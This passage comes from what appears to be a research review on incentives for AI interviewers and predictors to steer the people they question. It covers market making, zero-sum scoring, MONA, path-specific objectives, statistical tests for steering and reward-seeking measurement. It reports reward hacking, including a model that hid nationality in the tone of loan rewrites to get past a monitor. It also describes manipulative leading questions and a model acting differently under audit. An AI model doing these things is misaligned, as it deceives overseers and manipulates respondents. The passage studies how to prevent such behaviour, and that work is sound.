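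Hubinger replied that misleading arguments stop earning reward once a good counterargument exists, because a predictor that accounts in advance for the counterargument won't change its forecast. This works for a false claim that one sentence can refute, but not for the coins, because correcting the estimate would take hundreds of coins and the person sees only 20.

The commenter suspected that, even with enough rounds to show every coin, the persuader would sometimes reveal nothing, to keep the predictor from settling on the right answer and ending the persuader's rewards. Hubinger answered that the kind of persuader he wants wouldn't do this, because it would take the predictor as it is and choose the best argument for the current round, without considering how its own habits affect what the predictor learns. When the commenter asked how to train such a persuader, Hubinger said that rewarding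 each step separately would at least not encourage planning ahead, but that ruling it out would require further checks, which might not work.

He had a different answer for a similar problem, in which the person must add up a long list of numbers but can add only two at a time. The persuader can quote the predictor's totals for each half of the list, leaving the person with one sum to check. If the predictor is right about single numbers, it can learn to be right about pairs, then fours, and so on. For the coins, the persuader might cite the predictor's totals of 310 heads in one half and 290 in the other. But the predictor's forecasts would then be part of the argument, so the predictor would regain some of the influence that market making was supposed to remove. A commenter also warned that the forecasts might support each other in a circle, with no step that the person could check.

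### A trial with language models

Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tried a simplified version of market making with existing language models. They prompted a model to answer a question with a probability, and separately prompted the same model to write a one-sentence argument that would move that probability as far as possible. The exchange ended after ten answers, or sooner if the last three probabilities were within 0.2 of each other. The table shows the change in accuracy from the first answer to the last, in percentage points, averaged over the models in each family.

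| Test | GPT | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 2.7 | 6.1 | 5.0 |
| Everyday dilemmas (Scruples) | 1.2 | 6.1 | 1.1 |
| General knowledge (CommonsenseQA 2.0) | 1.0 | 6.7 | 0.9 |
| Basic moral judgements (ETHICS) | 1.8 | 6.1 | 0.7 |
| Fairness (ETHICS) | −1.0 | 10.0 | −0.9 |

The gains varied widely between models. Llama's average gain on common misconceptions comes mostly from its largest model, which improved by 17 points, while the other three improved by about 1 point on average. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 11 to 18 points on every test.

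These models were prompted but not trained on either reward, and no people took part. The model that gave the probabilities was also answering the question, so it was both the predictor and the one being persuaded. The experiment can therefore show that exchanging arguments helps some models correct their answers, but not that market making keeps prediction separate from influence. The gains in the table compare each model's last answer with its first, so they may come partly from having another chance to think. In a separate comparison with debate, Gho and colleagues report accuracy up to 8% higher for market making, although debate sometimes produced larger gains. They told the persuader not to make anything up, but training might override that instruction.

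### Grading each argument by the final view

Hubinger's persuader earns as much for misleading someone as for correcting them if the forecast moves equally far. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, study a related problem, in which a seller of information profits by leaving out context. In their example, a buyer thinks an event has a 10% chance. A persuasive claim raises this to 40%, but the claim with its context raises it only to 20%. When the expected logarithmic score is calculated from the buyer's beliefs after reading, the claim alone improves it by 0.311 and the claim with its context by 0.044, so the seller earns more by hiding the context.

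Their solution for markets is the Recursive Inspection Protocol. The buyer sends an AI agent to read what sellers are offering and decide what to buy. Before deciding, the agent can buy information about those offers, such as a fact-check, from the same market. Another agent can do the same for the fact-checks, and so on down to a set depth. The buyer then makes the original decision using everything the agents bought. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that, before seeing the offers, a buyer can expect to do at least as well with this protocol as with any other method that follows the same rules about which information is available at each step.

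The protocol suits information that sellers already have. Models in training have to produce the information, so the same paper proposes a separate mechanism for them, which extends market making beyond yes-or-no forecasts. Several copies of a model add information in turn until none can increase its reward by adding more. After seeing everything, the person estimates how much each addition improved the decision. In the example, the person finishes at 20%. Measured against that final estimate, the misleading claim made the forecast worse and receives −0.047, while the context receives 0.092. Hubinger's reward would have given 0.30 for the claim and 0.20 for the context.

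This is an improvement, but it still treats the person's final view as the standard. If the person is mistaken after the last argument, the arguments that led to the mistake earn the reward. Another problem, described by Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, is that a model may not make a correct claim when a misleading rebuttal takes little effort to produce and a lot to answer.

### Rewarding an interviewer for surprise

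A developer could apply the same separation to an interviewer by training one model to predict the replies and another to ask the questions, then rewarding the questioner when the predictor does poorly. The simplest reward is the predictor's logarithmic score with its sign reversed. Asking whether Dana would like more pay would then earn almost nothing, so the reward would not favor easy questions.

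It could instead earn a reward for moving a forecast, like Hubinger's persuader. The table compares these rewards for the pharmacists in the earlier example, half of whom would accept a transfer to the clinic, and for a request to call a coin toss. The first reward is in nats and the others are average changes in probability, so values are comparable only within a column.

| Question | Surprise at the reply | Change in the forecast of the later answer | Change in the forecast of the baseline answer |
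|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Diagnostic | 0.693 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Leading | 0.325 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Coin toss | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |

Rewarding surprise favors the diagnostic question over the leading one, but the coin toss scores just as well as the diagnostic question. A questioner could also earn this reward by confusing people. If it asked Dana whether she would disagree that staying isn't undesirable, she might pick an answer almost at random. It could also make her answers less predictable by bringing up something upsetting before asking questions she would normally answer steadily.

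Some methods of creating false memories would also increase the reward for surprise. In Loftus and Palmer's experiment, for example, the word "smashed" made answers about broken glass harder to predict, so using it would raise the reward by 0.26. An interviewer trained this way might learn to suggest false details that an asked-answer score would discourage.

Rewarding changes in the forecast of the later answer removes the reward for coin tosses, but it ranks the leading question highest because that question moves the forecast from 50% to 95%. Once the predictor had learned to expect that question, it would forecast 95% from the start and the reward would disappear. The questioner would then score higher by finding a new way to change the respondent's mind, perhaps in the opposite direction. A respondent interviewed this way might finish less sure of their own views than when they started.

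The last column avoids these problems as long as the predictor interprets the replies correctly. If it doesn't, the questioner can earn a reward by moving the forecast the wrong way, for example with a trick question that makes people who would accept the transfer sound as if they would refuse. Rewarding only improvements in the forecast's score against the baseline answer would remove that incentive. With an honest, well-informed predictor, this amounts to rewarding information gain. But the developer then needs the baseline answers, and could use them to grade a single interviewer without separating the two jobs.

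## Training methods that remove the incentive

Developers can also change the training so that an interviewer gains nothing by influencing its respondents. No published study seems to have tested these methods on an interviewer trained to predict answers, so the table shows only what each should do in principle.

| Method | Removes the reward for easy questions | Removes the reward for steering | What it needs |
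|---|---|---|---|
| Grading predictors against each other | Yes | Yes | Predictors with the same information |
| Grading against baseline answers | Yes | Yes | Answers from before the interview |
| Training the predictor on past interviews only | Yes, for the predictor | Yes, for the predictor | A separate way to choose questions |
| Asking random questions from a fixed list | Yes | Partly | A list that the model didn't write |
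| Rewarding only short-term effects | No | Slow steering only | An overseer who can judge each question |
| Scoring as if the respondent's views hadn't changed | No | Changed beliefs only | A causal model of the respondent |

### Grading predictors against each other

Zero-sum scoring, which Hudson proposed, gives each predictor its own score minus the average score of the others on the same outcome. With n predictors, predictor i expects

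s(pᵢ, q) − [1/(n − 1)] Σ s(pⱼ, q)

where the sum runs over the other predictors, and s(p, q) is the expected score of forecast p when the true probabilities are q. The score s can be any symmetric, strictly proper rule, such as the logarithmic score.

Suppose two predictors both know how Dana responds to each wording, and both forecast honestly. Each has an expected logarithmic score of −1.096 on the neutral question about leaving and −0.394 on the leading question, so the difference between their scores is zero on both. Switching to the leading question raised the expected score by 0.702 under an asked-answer score, but it doesn't change this difference. The difference is also zero when she is asked whether she would like more pay, so the method removes the reward for easy questions as well as for steering. It also gives no reward for confusing her, since a less predictable answer lowers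 both predictors' scores equally.

The two predictors still have an incentive to forecast accurately. Neither can change the other's forecast, so each can outscore the other only by making its own forecast more accurate.

### Why lying doesn't pay

Hudson designed zero-sum scoring for decision makers who use forecasts to choose between actions. A single predictor can gain by making a good action look bad, because the decision maker then doesn't take that action and the forecast is never checked. Hudson's main theorem shows that zero-sum scoring avoids this problem when there are two or more predictors and they all know the true probabilities. The decision maker believes the most favourable forecast for each action, then takes the action that looks best.

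The theorem is about equilibria, in which no predictor can gain by changing only its own forecasts. Everyone forecasting honestly is one equilibrium. In any others, the decision maker still takes the action they would prefer if they knew the truth, and every predictor is honest about that action.

The proof begins with the fact that every predictor's expected score is zero in equilibrium. An honest predictor's expected score is never negative, because no rival can outscore an honest forecast on average. The scores also add up to zero, so one predictor's expected score can be positive only if another's is negative. A set of forecasts is therefore not an equilibrium if any predictor could get a positive expected score.

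Take the earlier example in which the first action has a 50% chance of success and the second has 25%. There are two kinds of lie that could lead to the wrong choice:

- Both predictors claim that the first action has only a 20% chance. The decision maker takes the second, and both predictors score zero. But if one of them switched to the true 50%, the decision maker would believe it and take the first action, and the honest predictor would expect to win by 0.223.
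- Both predictors claim that the second action has a 60% chance, so the decision maker takes it. If one of them corrected its forecast to 25%, the other's claim would still get the action chosen, and the honest predictor would expect to win by 0.253.

Predictors have no strict reason to be honest about actions that nobody takes. But if a predictor lies too much about such an action, its rival can get that action chosen and win.

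Hudson also proves that zero-sum scoring is essentially the only way to get this result. If a symmetric rule works for every consistent set of preferences, it must have the form above, plus at most an amount that depends only on the other predictors' forecasts. Hudson concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident. The proof assumes that the decision maker doesn't choose at random, and it doesn't cover methods that change which answers count.

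### The toy experiments

Hudson tested the idea in a simulation with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight numbers describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network set the true probability of each outcome. A simulated decision maker with random preferences favoured the actions that looked best given the forecasts. Hudson built in the incentive to manipulate by making each training update account for how the forecast changed the decision maker's choice.

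One group of models, trained with an ordinary score, became the most accurate about the action the decision maker took, partly because the models pushed the decision maker towards predictable actions. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving.

Hudson tested two forms of zero-sum scoring. A model competed either against a copy that made identical forecasts or against a version of itself with different parts of the network randomly switched off, which made slightly different forecasts. Both forms increased accuracy for the chosen action and across all actions, and the decision maker's results kept improving.

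In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to manipulate. Competing against an identical copy reduced the manipulation about as well as removing the reward for it. Competing against the slightly different version reduced it faster and further than removing the reward. Hudson speculates that this is because, when the predictors disagree slightly, the more accurate one benefits if a neglected action is chosen, but Hudson gave a different explanation in an earlier draft.

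The results held up when Hudson changed the scoring rule, added predictors, or averaged the forecasts instead of using the most favourable one. But the decision maker's choice was always partly random, so the experiments don't test the case covered by the main theorem, in which the decision maker always chooses the best-looking action. The slightly different versions also disagreed at random, so neither was consistently better informed.

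### When one predictor knows more

If the predictors have different information, the incentive can return. In the extreme case, Dana's interviewer competes against a rival that has no information and always gives each of the three answers a one-third chance. The rival scores −1.099 whichever answer Dana gives. Subtracting this constant from the interviewer's score doesn't change the gap between questions, so the leading question is again worth 0.702 more than the neutral one.

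*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) describes a similar problem with experts who are rewarded for improving on the previous forecast. A manager is choosing between two developers, and the current forecasts give developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80% chance. An expert believes A's chance is actually 70% and agrees with the forecast for B. The expert can improve only the forecast for A, and can earn a reward for doing so only if the manager hires A, so the expert has an incentive to make B look incompetent.

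An interviewer that both chooses the questions and predicts the answers would have the same kind of advantage. If it had read Dana's CV and its rival had not, it could ask her where she trained. It might also have discovered an innocent-looking phrase that makes 90% of people like her say yes. If the rival forecasts the neutral 35/30/35, the interviewer expects to outscore it by 0.663. Once the rival learns what the phrase does, the reward disappears, and the interviewer has to find another phrase. It would therefore be rewarded for steering answers in ways that its rival hasn't yet recognised.

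The developer can equalise the information by taking both forecasts from copies of the same model that see only the transcript and the new question. The copies mustn't see the interviewer's private reasoning, which could reveal why the interviewer chose the question. But if the two forecasts always score the same, nothing rewards the interviewer for asking good questions either.

Having a separate model choose the questions solves part of this problem. That model would get no share of either predictor's score, so it couldn't gain from a gap in their knowledge. But it would need its own reward, and the simplest options, such as rewarding surprise, bring back other problems.

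The developer could instead have a fixed procedure choose each question from a list, using the predictors' forecasts. Each predictor would forecast the reply to every candidate question together with the respondent's baseline answer on the target, and the procedure would ask the question with the highest information gain. Hudson's theorem should apply, because it allows any consistent ranking of the forecasts. Searching the list needn't take long, because Hudson proves that the number of comparisons grows only with the logarithm of the number of actions. A thousand questions would take about ten comparisons. However, the procedure can't invent a question, and grading the forecasts still requires baseline answers.

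### Grading against answers the interview can't change

Before the interview, each respondent gives baseline answers on a short form with questions drawn at random from a larger bank. The interviewer never sees the form, and its reward depends on how well the predictor forecasts those answers from the transcript. The interviewer therefore can't increase its reward by using obvious or leading questions to make replies more predictable.

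This method assumes that filling in the form doesn't affect the respondent. Someone who has just ticked "unsure" about leaving a job may feel bound to stand by that answer in the interview. The form also takes up respondents' time, and reinforcement learning would need a completed one for every training interview. The model could also score well by asking the questions on the form again. That isn't steering, but a high score would then be weak evidence that the model had learned anything more general about the person. The developer would therefore have to block questions too close to the ones in the bank.

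Training the predictor only on past interviews removes the incentive to influence replies or ask easy questions. The replies are already fixed, and the predictor doesn't choose the questions.

The protection covers only the predictor. If the developer also trained the model that asks the questions on the same transcripts, and rewarded the transcripts with the best forecasts, that model would still learn to prefer leading questions. The interviews must also come from a source that the current system didn't influence, since repeated retraining on its own transcripts could produce the gradual drift described earlier. A predictor that has seen only old questions may also be poor at forecasting answers to new kinds of questions.

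Training on historical data first doesn't give lasting protection either. It didn't change Hudson's results much, so apparently the models still learned to manipulate once later training rewarded it.

### Asking some questions at random

A developer can also stop the interviewer from choosing which questions are scored. In the simplest version, a program draws a few questions at random from a fixed list during the interview, and only the replies to those count towards the score. The model then can't earn points by picking easy questions, but it can still steer the replies, because its own questions may influence the answers to the random ones that follow.

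Chen and colleagues' method deals with the more specific problem of a predictor that lies about its forecasts to affect which question comes next. The developer gives every question on the list some chance of being asked, then divides the score by that chance. If d is the probability of asking the question, the predictor receives

(1/d) × s(p, answer)

A question with a 10% chance of being asked counts ten times as much when it comes up, so on average every question on the list counts equally.

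In the earlier example, one question has true odds of 50/50 and the other 90/10. An honest predictor's expected total score is −0.693 − 0.325 = −1.018, whichever question the developer favours. Falsely reporting 95/5 for the first question lowers that total to −1.849. Without the correction, the same false report raised the expected score from −0.693 to −0.325.

Chen and colleagues prove that no scoring rule can make honesty strictly best in this kind of market unless every option has some chance of being chosen. They see this as a serious practical problem, because a manager who knows that one developer is faster won't want to risk hiring the slower one. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) raises the same objection, that the decision maker must sometimes choose an option forecast to be worse.

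The objection matters less for interviews, where a dull question wastes only half a minute. The larger problem is noise in training. If a question has a 1% chance of being asked, its score is multiplied by a hundred when it is asked, so a few unlikely questions could dominate the results. Hudson shows that with competing predictors, the developer can limit the randomising to options they would be willing to take.

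Someone other than the interviewer also has to write the list of questions. Otherwise, the interviewer can fill it with easy or leading questions and raise its total score without lying about any of them.

### Rewarding only short-term effects

Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action for everything that follows, so a model could learn to spend ten questions changing someone's mind. For example, asking Dana "What bothers you most about your job?" might score −2.0 because the reply is hard to predict, but make Dana's next three answers easier to predict, raising their scores from −1.1 to −0.4 each. The total would be −3.2, compared with −4.4 for four ordinary questions, so a model rewarded for the total would learn to open with the question about Dana's job. A model rewarded only for predicting the next reply would learn to ask an ordinary question instead, because −1.1 is better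 than −2.0.

The trouble with short-sighted training is that good interviews also need planning. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to supply the planning without the long-term reward. In their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, an overseer judges how useful each action is likely to be later, and the reward for the action is

immediate reward + overseer's approval

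Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent whose reward excludes later results has no incentive to control later states or rewards, though it may still have an incentive to mislead the overseer.

They tested this with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, on synthetic loan applications. The model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewrite alone. In the data, nationality always matched the correct decision, while cash flow matched it only 70% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its rewrite. In one example, it described an English applicant's finances more negatively than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant, and a monitor looking for mentions of nationality missed it. With MONA, the model scored about as well as is possible without using nationality,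 and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

The method doesn't help when a single action is enough to earn the undeserved reward. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that tells users what they already believe. A leading question is similar, because the interviewer gets the reward with the next reply. The method also doesn't remove the immediate reward for easy questions.

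A developer could stop scoring the interviewer on how well it predicts the answers it elicits, and instead reward it for questions the overseer approves before the respondent replies. The reply would then have no effect on the reward, so the interviewer would gain nothing by influencing it. This would depend on the overseer's ability to spot leading and obvious questions, and the interviewer would have an incentive to make such questions look useful.

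The approval must also not depend on what happens afterwards. In another version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model make the decision and used the result as the approval, and the hidden signals came back. An interviewer would have the same problem if the overseer approved questions by trying them on a simulated Dana and checking how predictable she became. Asking an expert to guess how predictable she would become could fail in the same way, since an expert who knew that a leading question worked would rate it highly.

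The method's main drawback is that the model won't learn a useful line of questioning if the overseer can't see why it works. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using the method on the systems of the time, both because of this drawback and because the risks from those systems were limited. They intended it for much more capable models.

### Leaving one path out of the score

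*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) instead lets an agent plan ahead but leaves one kind of influence out of its reward. The method starts with a causal diagram, which uses arrows to show what affects what. A simple diagram of Dana's interview has four boxes: the question, her views, her reply and the score. Arrows run from the question to her views, from her views to her reply, and from her reply to the score. Another runs directly from the question to her reply, because wording can change what she says even if her views stay the same.

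An agent can have an incentive to control something if a chain of arrows in a causal diagram runs from its action, through that thing, to its score. Here, one chain runs from the question through Dana's views to the score. A path-specific objective cuts the arrow from the question to her views when calculating the reward. The training program does this by calculating what the score would have been if Dana had held the views she would have had after some default question.

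In the pharmacist example, the leading question made 95% of respondents say they would accept a transfer, which raised the held-out score after the interview from −0.693 to −0.199. If the program holds their original views fixed, half accept and half refuse, and the expected score returns to −0.693.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt give the example of an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is blocking the short route. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects a reward of 10. The path-specific agent takes the long route for a reward of 1, because its reward is calculated as if the person were still standing there. But if the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short route. An interviewer trained this way could adapt if Dana changed her mind after talking to her sister, but it would gain nothing by changing her mind itself.

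The developer needs to estimate what the respondent's views would have been without the interviewer's influence. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt suggest simulating a trusted default policy, assuming a rule for how views normally change, or holding views fixed at their starting values. Grading against baseline answers is close to the third option.

Cutting the arrow to Dana's views removes the reward for changing what she believes, but the direct arrow from the question to the reply remains. The model could still score well by eliciting a polite yes or by asking about pay. A developer could deal with the polite yes by scoring the reply she would have given to a neutral version of the same question. She can't answer both versions afresh, so the developer would mostly have to do this in simulation.

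The method also requires someone to draw the diagram, decide which influences are unacceptable, and find a way to measure beliefs. For effects that take more than one step, experiments alone can't identify the quantity the method needs, so the developer must rely on a simulator or further assumptions.

### Influence without an incentive

A system can still influence people after the reward for doing so is removed. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tested their method in Krueger and colleagues' news simulation, where people become more interested in whatever topics they see. The recommender's accuracy was similar to that under ordinary training, and users' preferences drifted more slowly, but they still drifted. Even random recommendations changed users' preferences somewhat. Accurate ones changed them faster because they showed people the same topics more often. Context swapping slowed the drift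 at first but led to more of it later, as the recommenders became more accurate.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt therefore say that their method is safe only if what it protects is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political preferences might qualify, since people already hear from many sides. The case is weaker for a half-formed wish to leave a job.

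The behaviour that a developer wants to reward may also influence people by accident. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt give the example of a user who would be radicalised by the content that interests them most. In an interview, asking whether Dana has ever turned down a job because of its night shifts might be the best way to learn about her, but it could also remind her how much she dislikes nights. A model rewarded for information gain about her original views would still ask the question. Models can also bring other habits from their earlier training, as when GPT-4 Turbo praised respondents' answers although nothing rewarded it for doing so.

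To limit influence, and not only stop rewarding it, a developer has to measure it and penalize it, as with the preference-shift penalties tested on recommenders. But penalizing every change would also discourage useful ones. Suppose Dana says on the form that she would refuse the transfer because she believes the clinic has night shifts. If the interviewer asks her to check the advertisement, she learns that the clinic has none and changes her mind. The interviewer gets no credit for this if it is scored against baseline answers, and it would lose points if changed answers were penalized.

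Baseline answers can also be shallow. Dana may tick "unsure" because she has ten seconds and hasn't thought about it, and grading a model on predicting that answer doesn't reward it for helping her think. The developer could give people a week and some neutral information before they fill in the form. The target would then be a more considered view that the interviewer still couldn't influence. That would correct some mistakes in advance, but it would miss anything Dana could only work out by talking it through.

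## Tests that detect steering

Even without a reward for steering, an interviewer might still change people's views, so a developer also has to test for it. Nobody seems to have run such a test on an interviewer trained to predict answers. Krueger and colleagues used unit tests to examine a training method, and Kong and colleagues compared targeted and generic questions to examine a reward, but neither study involved people whose views could change. The randomized comparison and its refinements are proposals that combine established methods from psychology and survey research. Researchers have already measured how consistently people repeat their answers and whether models follow their graders, but in work on digital twins and coding models.

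### A randomized comparison

The most direct test assigns people at random to three groups. The first talks to the trained interviewer, the second answers a fixed set of neutral questions, and the third has no interview. Later, everyone answers the same held-out questions on a plain form that the interviewer had no part in writing.

The second group is needed because any interview can change people a little, as even the fixed request for reasons did in Austin and colleagues' experiment. Comparing the first two groups separates this interviewer's effect from the effect of being asked at all. To find out whether prediction training causes the interviewer's effect, the developer would need a fourth group, which talks to the model as it was before that training.

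The simplest sign of steering is a shift in the average answer. An interviewer that pushes some people's answers up and others' down might not shift the average, but it could make the answers less varied, for example by moving everyone towards the middle of the scale.

The third sign is that predictions fit what people say after the interview much better than what they said before, which suggests that the interview changed them. This can happen even when the average and variety of the answers stay the same. Suppose half of the respondents would say yes 70% of the time and the other half would say yes 30% of the time. An honest interviewer finds out which way each person leans, forecasts 70/30, and expects a logarithmic score of −0.611. Another interviewer finds out the same thing, then strengthens each person's leaning until they stick to it 95% of the time. Half of the answers are still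 yes, so the group's average and variety don't change, but the second interviewer's 95/5 forecasts score −0.199 against the later answers and −0.935 against the baseline answers.

The gap could have causes other than steering, such as news that reached everyone between the two forms, so the developer should compare it with the gap in the neutral-interview group, using a predictor tuned for that group. Even a clear difference wouldn't show that the change was harmful, because an interview that helped people make up their minds would produce the same pattern.

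The analysis must also include everyone assigned to a group. If people with unusual views find the trained interviewer irritating and leave, the remaining answers will look more uniform even though nobody's opinion has changed. The developer should ask those who leave to fill in the final form.

An interviewer that picks easy questions should score high on predicting the answers it elicits, while its predictions on held-out questions improve little. This pattern isn't conclusive, because even the careful hour-long interviews in Su and colleagues' study barely improved predictions. A second predictor that sees each question but not the rest of the transcript would help identify the cause. If it predicts the replies just as well, the interviewer's high score doesn't come from knowing the person.

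Both an obvious question and a leading one would fail that check. To tell them apart, the developer could write a neutral version of each suspicious question and give the two versions to random halves of a new sample. "Would you like more pay?" gets a lopsided answer however it is worded, but the question that moves Dana from 35% yes to 90% gets one only in its leading version. A dozen or so people per version would probably be enough to show a difference that large. A wording that moves answers only from 50% yes to 60% would take nearly 400 per version. This comparison would miss a question that steers people only because of the conversation before it.

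### When the baseline form changes people

The baseline form may change how people respond to the interview, either by committing them to an answer or by prompting them to think about a topic for the first time.

The Solomon four-group design, which the psychologist Richard Solomon described in 1949, measures the form's effect by giving it to only half of the people. The percentages in the table are invented.

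| Group | Form beforehand | Trained interviewer | Say yes later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | 58% |
| 2 | Yes | No | 50% |
| 3 | No | Yes | 70% |
| 4 | No | No | 50% |

The interview added 8 percentage points among people who had filled in the form and 20 among those who hadn't. Groups 2 and 4 gave the same answers, so the form had no effect on its own, but it reduced the effect of the interview. A developer who tested only the first two groups would have badly underestimated the effect on ordinary users, who won't have filled in a form first.

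Groups 3 and 4 have no baseline answers, so the developer can't check individual forecasts against them. The developer can still use group 4's later answers to estimate what group 3 would have said on average without the interview. Adding the neutral fixed interview, with and without the form, brings the design to six groups.

If the interview had the same effect with and without the form, the developer could trust the baseline comparison more. But the result would apply only to that form and those questions, and ruling out a modest difference would take a large study.

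### How many people the study needs

For a difference in averages between two groups of equal size, the usual formula for the number of people in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the difference in standard deviations. The 1.96 allows a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, which is the chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, n is about 1,570, so three groups need about 4,700 people. A difference of 0.18, roughly the shift in immigration views that Austin and colleagues found when the interview came first, needs only about 485 per group. A difference of 0.05 needs about 6,300.

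If baseline answers have a correlation of 0.7 with the later answers, adjusting for them roughly halves the required sample, to about 800 people per group for a difference of 0.1. Testing whether the baseline form changes the interview's effect requires more people, because it compares two differences, each with its own error. Detecting a change of 0.1 in the effect takes about 3,140 people in each of the four Solomon groups.

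Detecting a change in the spread of answers requires a separate sample size calculation. If answers roughly follow a bell curve, detecting a 10% fall in the standard deviation would take about 710 people per group, and detecting a 5% fall would take about 3,000.

If the developer tests 1,570 people per group and finds no difference in the average, the 95% interval would still run from about −0.07 to 0.07 standard deviations. By a standard conversion, a shift of 0.07 would turn an even split into about 53/47, or some 28,000 extra yes answers per million people interviewed. An average effect this small could also hide a large effect on a few people. If the interviewer moved one respondent in twenty by one standard deviation and didn't affect the others, the average would move by only 0.05 standard deviations.

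A null result also applies only to topics on the form. And it doesn't show that the transcripts are accurate. If Dana says yes to be polite and then gives her real view on the final form, the two groups will match even though her recorded reply was wrong.

### Interviewer variance

People questioned by the same interviewer tend to give similar answers, perhaps because one interviewer sounds sceptical and another nods a lot. Survey researchers call the resulting variation between interviewers' results interviewer variance. They estimate it by randomly assigning respondents to interviewers and calculating ρ, the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between interviewers.

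If the same model conducts every interview and its habits steer people's answers, adding more respondents won't average the effect out. A study of one model also can't show whether the training method usually produces steering or whether it arose by chance in that run. The developer could train several interviewers in the same way from different random starting points and divide the respondents among them.

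This would also catch steering that the overall average misses. Since a certain yes scores the same as a certain no, separate training runs may well settle on opposite directions. If five of ten interviewers raise answers by 0.3 standard deviations and the other five lower them by the same amount, the overall average doesn't change, but about 8% of the variation in answers comes from which interviewer a person got.

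Using several interviewers increases the number of respondents needed. If each one talks to m people, the uncertainty in the average grows as if the sample were smaller by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With ten interviewers, 157 respondents each and a ρ of only 0.01, the factor is 2.56, so the 1,570 respondents are worth about 610 independent ones. Finding no interviewer variance wouldn't rule out steering, because ten models that all push answers in the same direction produce none. The comparison with the neutral interview would have to detect this shared steering.

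### How accurate an honest predictor can be

Another possible warning sign is that the interviewer predicts people's answers more accurately than the noise in those answers should allow. Recent studies of digital twins have measured this noise with Twin-2K-500, a public dataset in which 2,058 Americans answered more than 500 questions over four surveys. The last survey repeated some of the earlier questions.

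*From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (Deng, Ye and Candogan, 2026) used questions, asked in two surveys, that show a product and a price and ask whether the person would buy it. Of 600 pairs of answers from 30 people, 85.0% were the same in both surveys (95% interval 81.0% to 88.5%). The best digital twin, which learned which earlier answers mattered for purchases, matched 62.3% of the answers in the first survey and 62.6% in the second. A developer should expect nearly equal accuracy in both surveys when nothing has pushed people towards the forecasts.

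Deng and colleagues treat the 85.0% agreement rate as a reference ceiling for prediction, but a predictor could beat it without any steering. Suppose everyone has a usual answer and gives it 91.8% of the time, independently in each survey. Two answers from the same person then agree 0.918² + 0.082² = 85% of the time, while a predictor that always chose the person's usual answer would be right 91.8% of the time. If instead 70% of people always give the same answer and the rest answer at random, agreement is again 85%, and so is the best possible accuracy. The limit without steering is therefore between 85% and 92% for these questions, depending on how inconsistency is distributed across people. An interviewer whose predictor was right 97% of the time would almost certainly have made people more consistent than they normally are.

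Today's twins score far enough below the limit that an interviewer could steer answers a great deal without reaching it. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) gives the dataset's original twins an average accuracy of 71.7%, or about 88% of people's own consistency. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) scores agreement from 0 to 1 on 68 of the repeated questions, and finds average agreement of 0.817 between people's two answers and 0.757 between a twin's answer and the person's later one. The twins also did worse on questions that people answered less consistently, with a correlation of 0.62, so some of their errors come from noise that no predictor could remove. A developer who compares interviewers on different questions should allow for this, because the interviewer whose questions people answer more consistently will look better.

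Interviews can bring a predictor closer to the limit. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes a project in which an AI interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each. On the General Social Survey, a predictor given the transcripts reached 0.83 of people's own two-week consistency, compared with 0.74 for one given only their demographics. A trained interviewer could produce the same gain by learning about people or by steering them, and comparing its score with the limit wouldn't show which.

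The repeat rate is more useful when compared between groups. If 85% of answers match the baseline in the group with no interview but only 75% do in the group tested after talking to the trained interviewer, the interview changed answers beyond ordinary noise. About 250 people per group would be enough to detect that difference. A rate well above 85% would also be suspicious, because the interviewer may have hardened people's existing views. An unchanged rate does not rule out steering, since hardening some people's views and changing others' could cancel out.

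Running all these comparisons on digital twins instead of people would be cheaper but could miss some steering. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* reports that the Twin-2K-500 twins reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects tested, so a twin that doesn't respond to a leading question might just lack the human weakness that the question exploits.

### Whether the model follows its grader

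The tests so far measure what happens to respondents, not why the model asks its questions. The reason matters because the model may behave differently outside the test. An interviewer that had merely picked up a habit of loaded wording would probably show it during an audit, but one that had worked out what its grader rewards might ask neutral questions during the audit and go back to leading ones afterwards.

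Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, developed a test for reward-seeking, which they define as the extent to which a model thinks about the process that scores it and acts on its beliefs about what that process rewards. A reward-seeking model can be indistinguishable from an honest one when the grader rewards what the developer wants, so the test makes the model believe that the two differ.

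They take two copies of a model and train each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and style guides. One copy reads that the grader rewards a certain habit and that users prefer the opposite. The other reads the reverse. Both copies then do the same tasks, and the researchers compare how often each shows the habit. If R is that rate, the result is

R(grader wants it, users don't) − R(users want it, grader doesn't)

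A positive number means the model favors its grader. The documents never show a model acting on these preferences, because the model being tested could then just copy that behavior.

Both halves of the contrast are necessary because, in early trials, when the researchers told the model about only one party's preference at a time, it assumed that the other parties agreed. They also avoid stating the preferences in the prompt, because models often recognise this as a test. One model wrote that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

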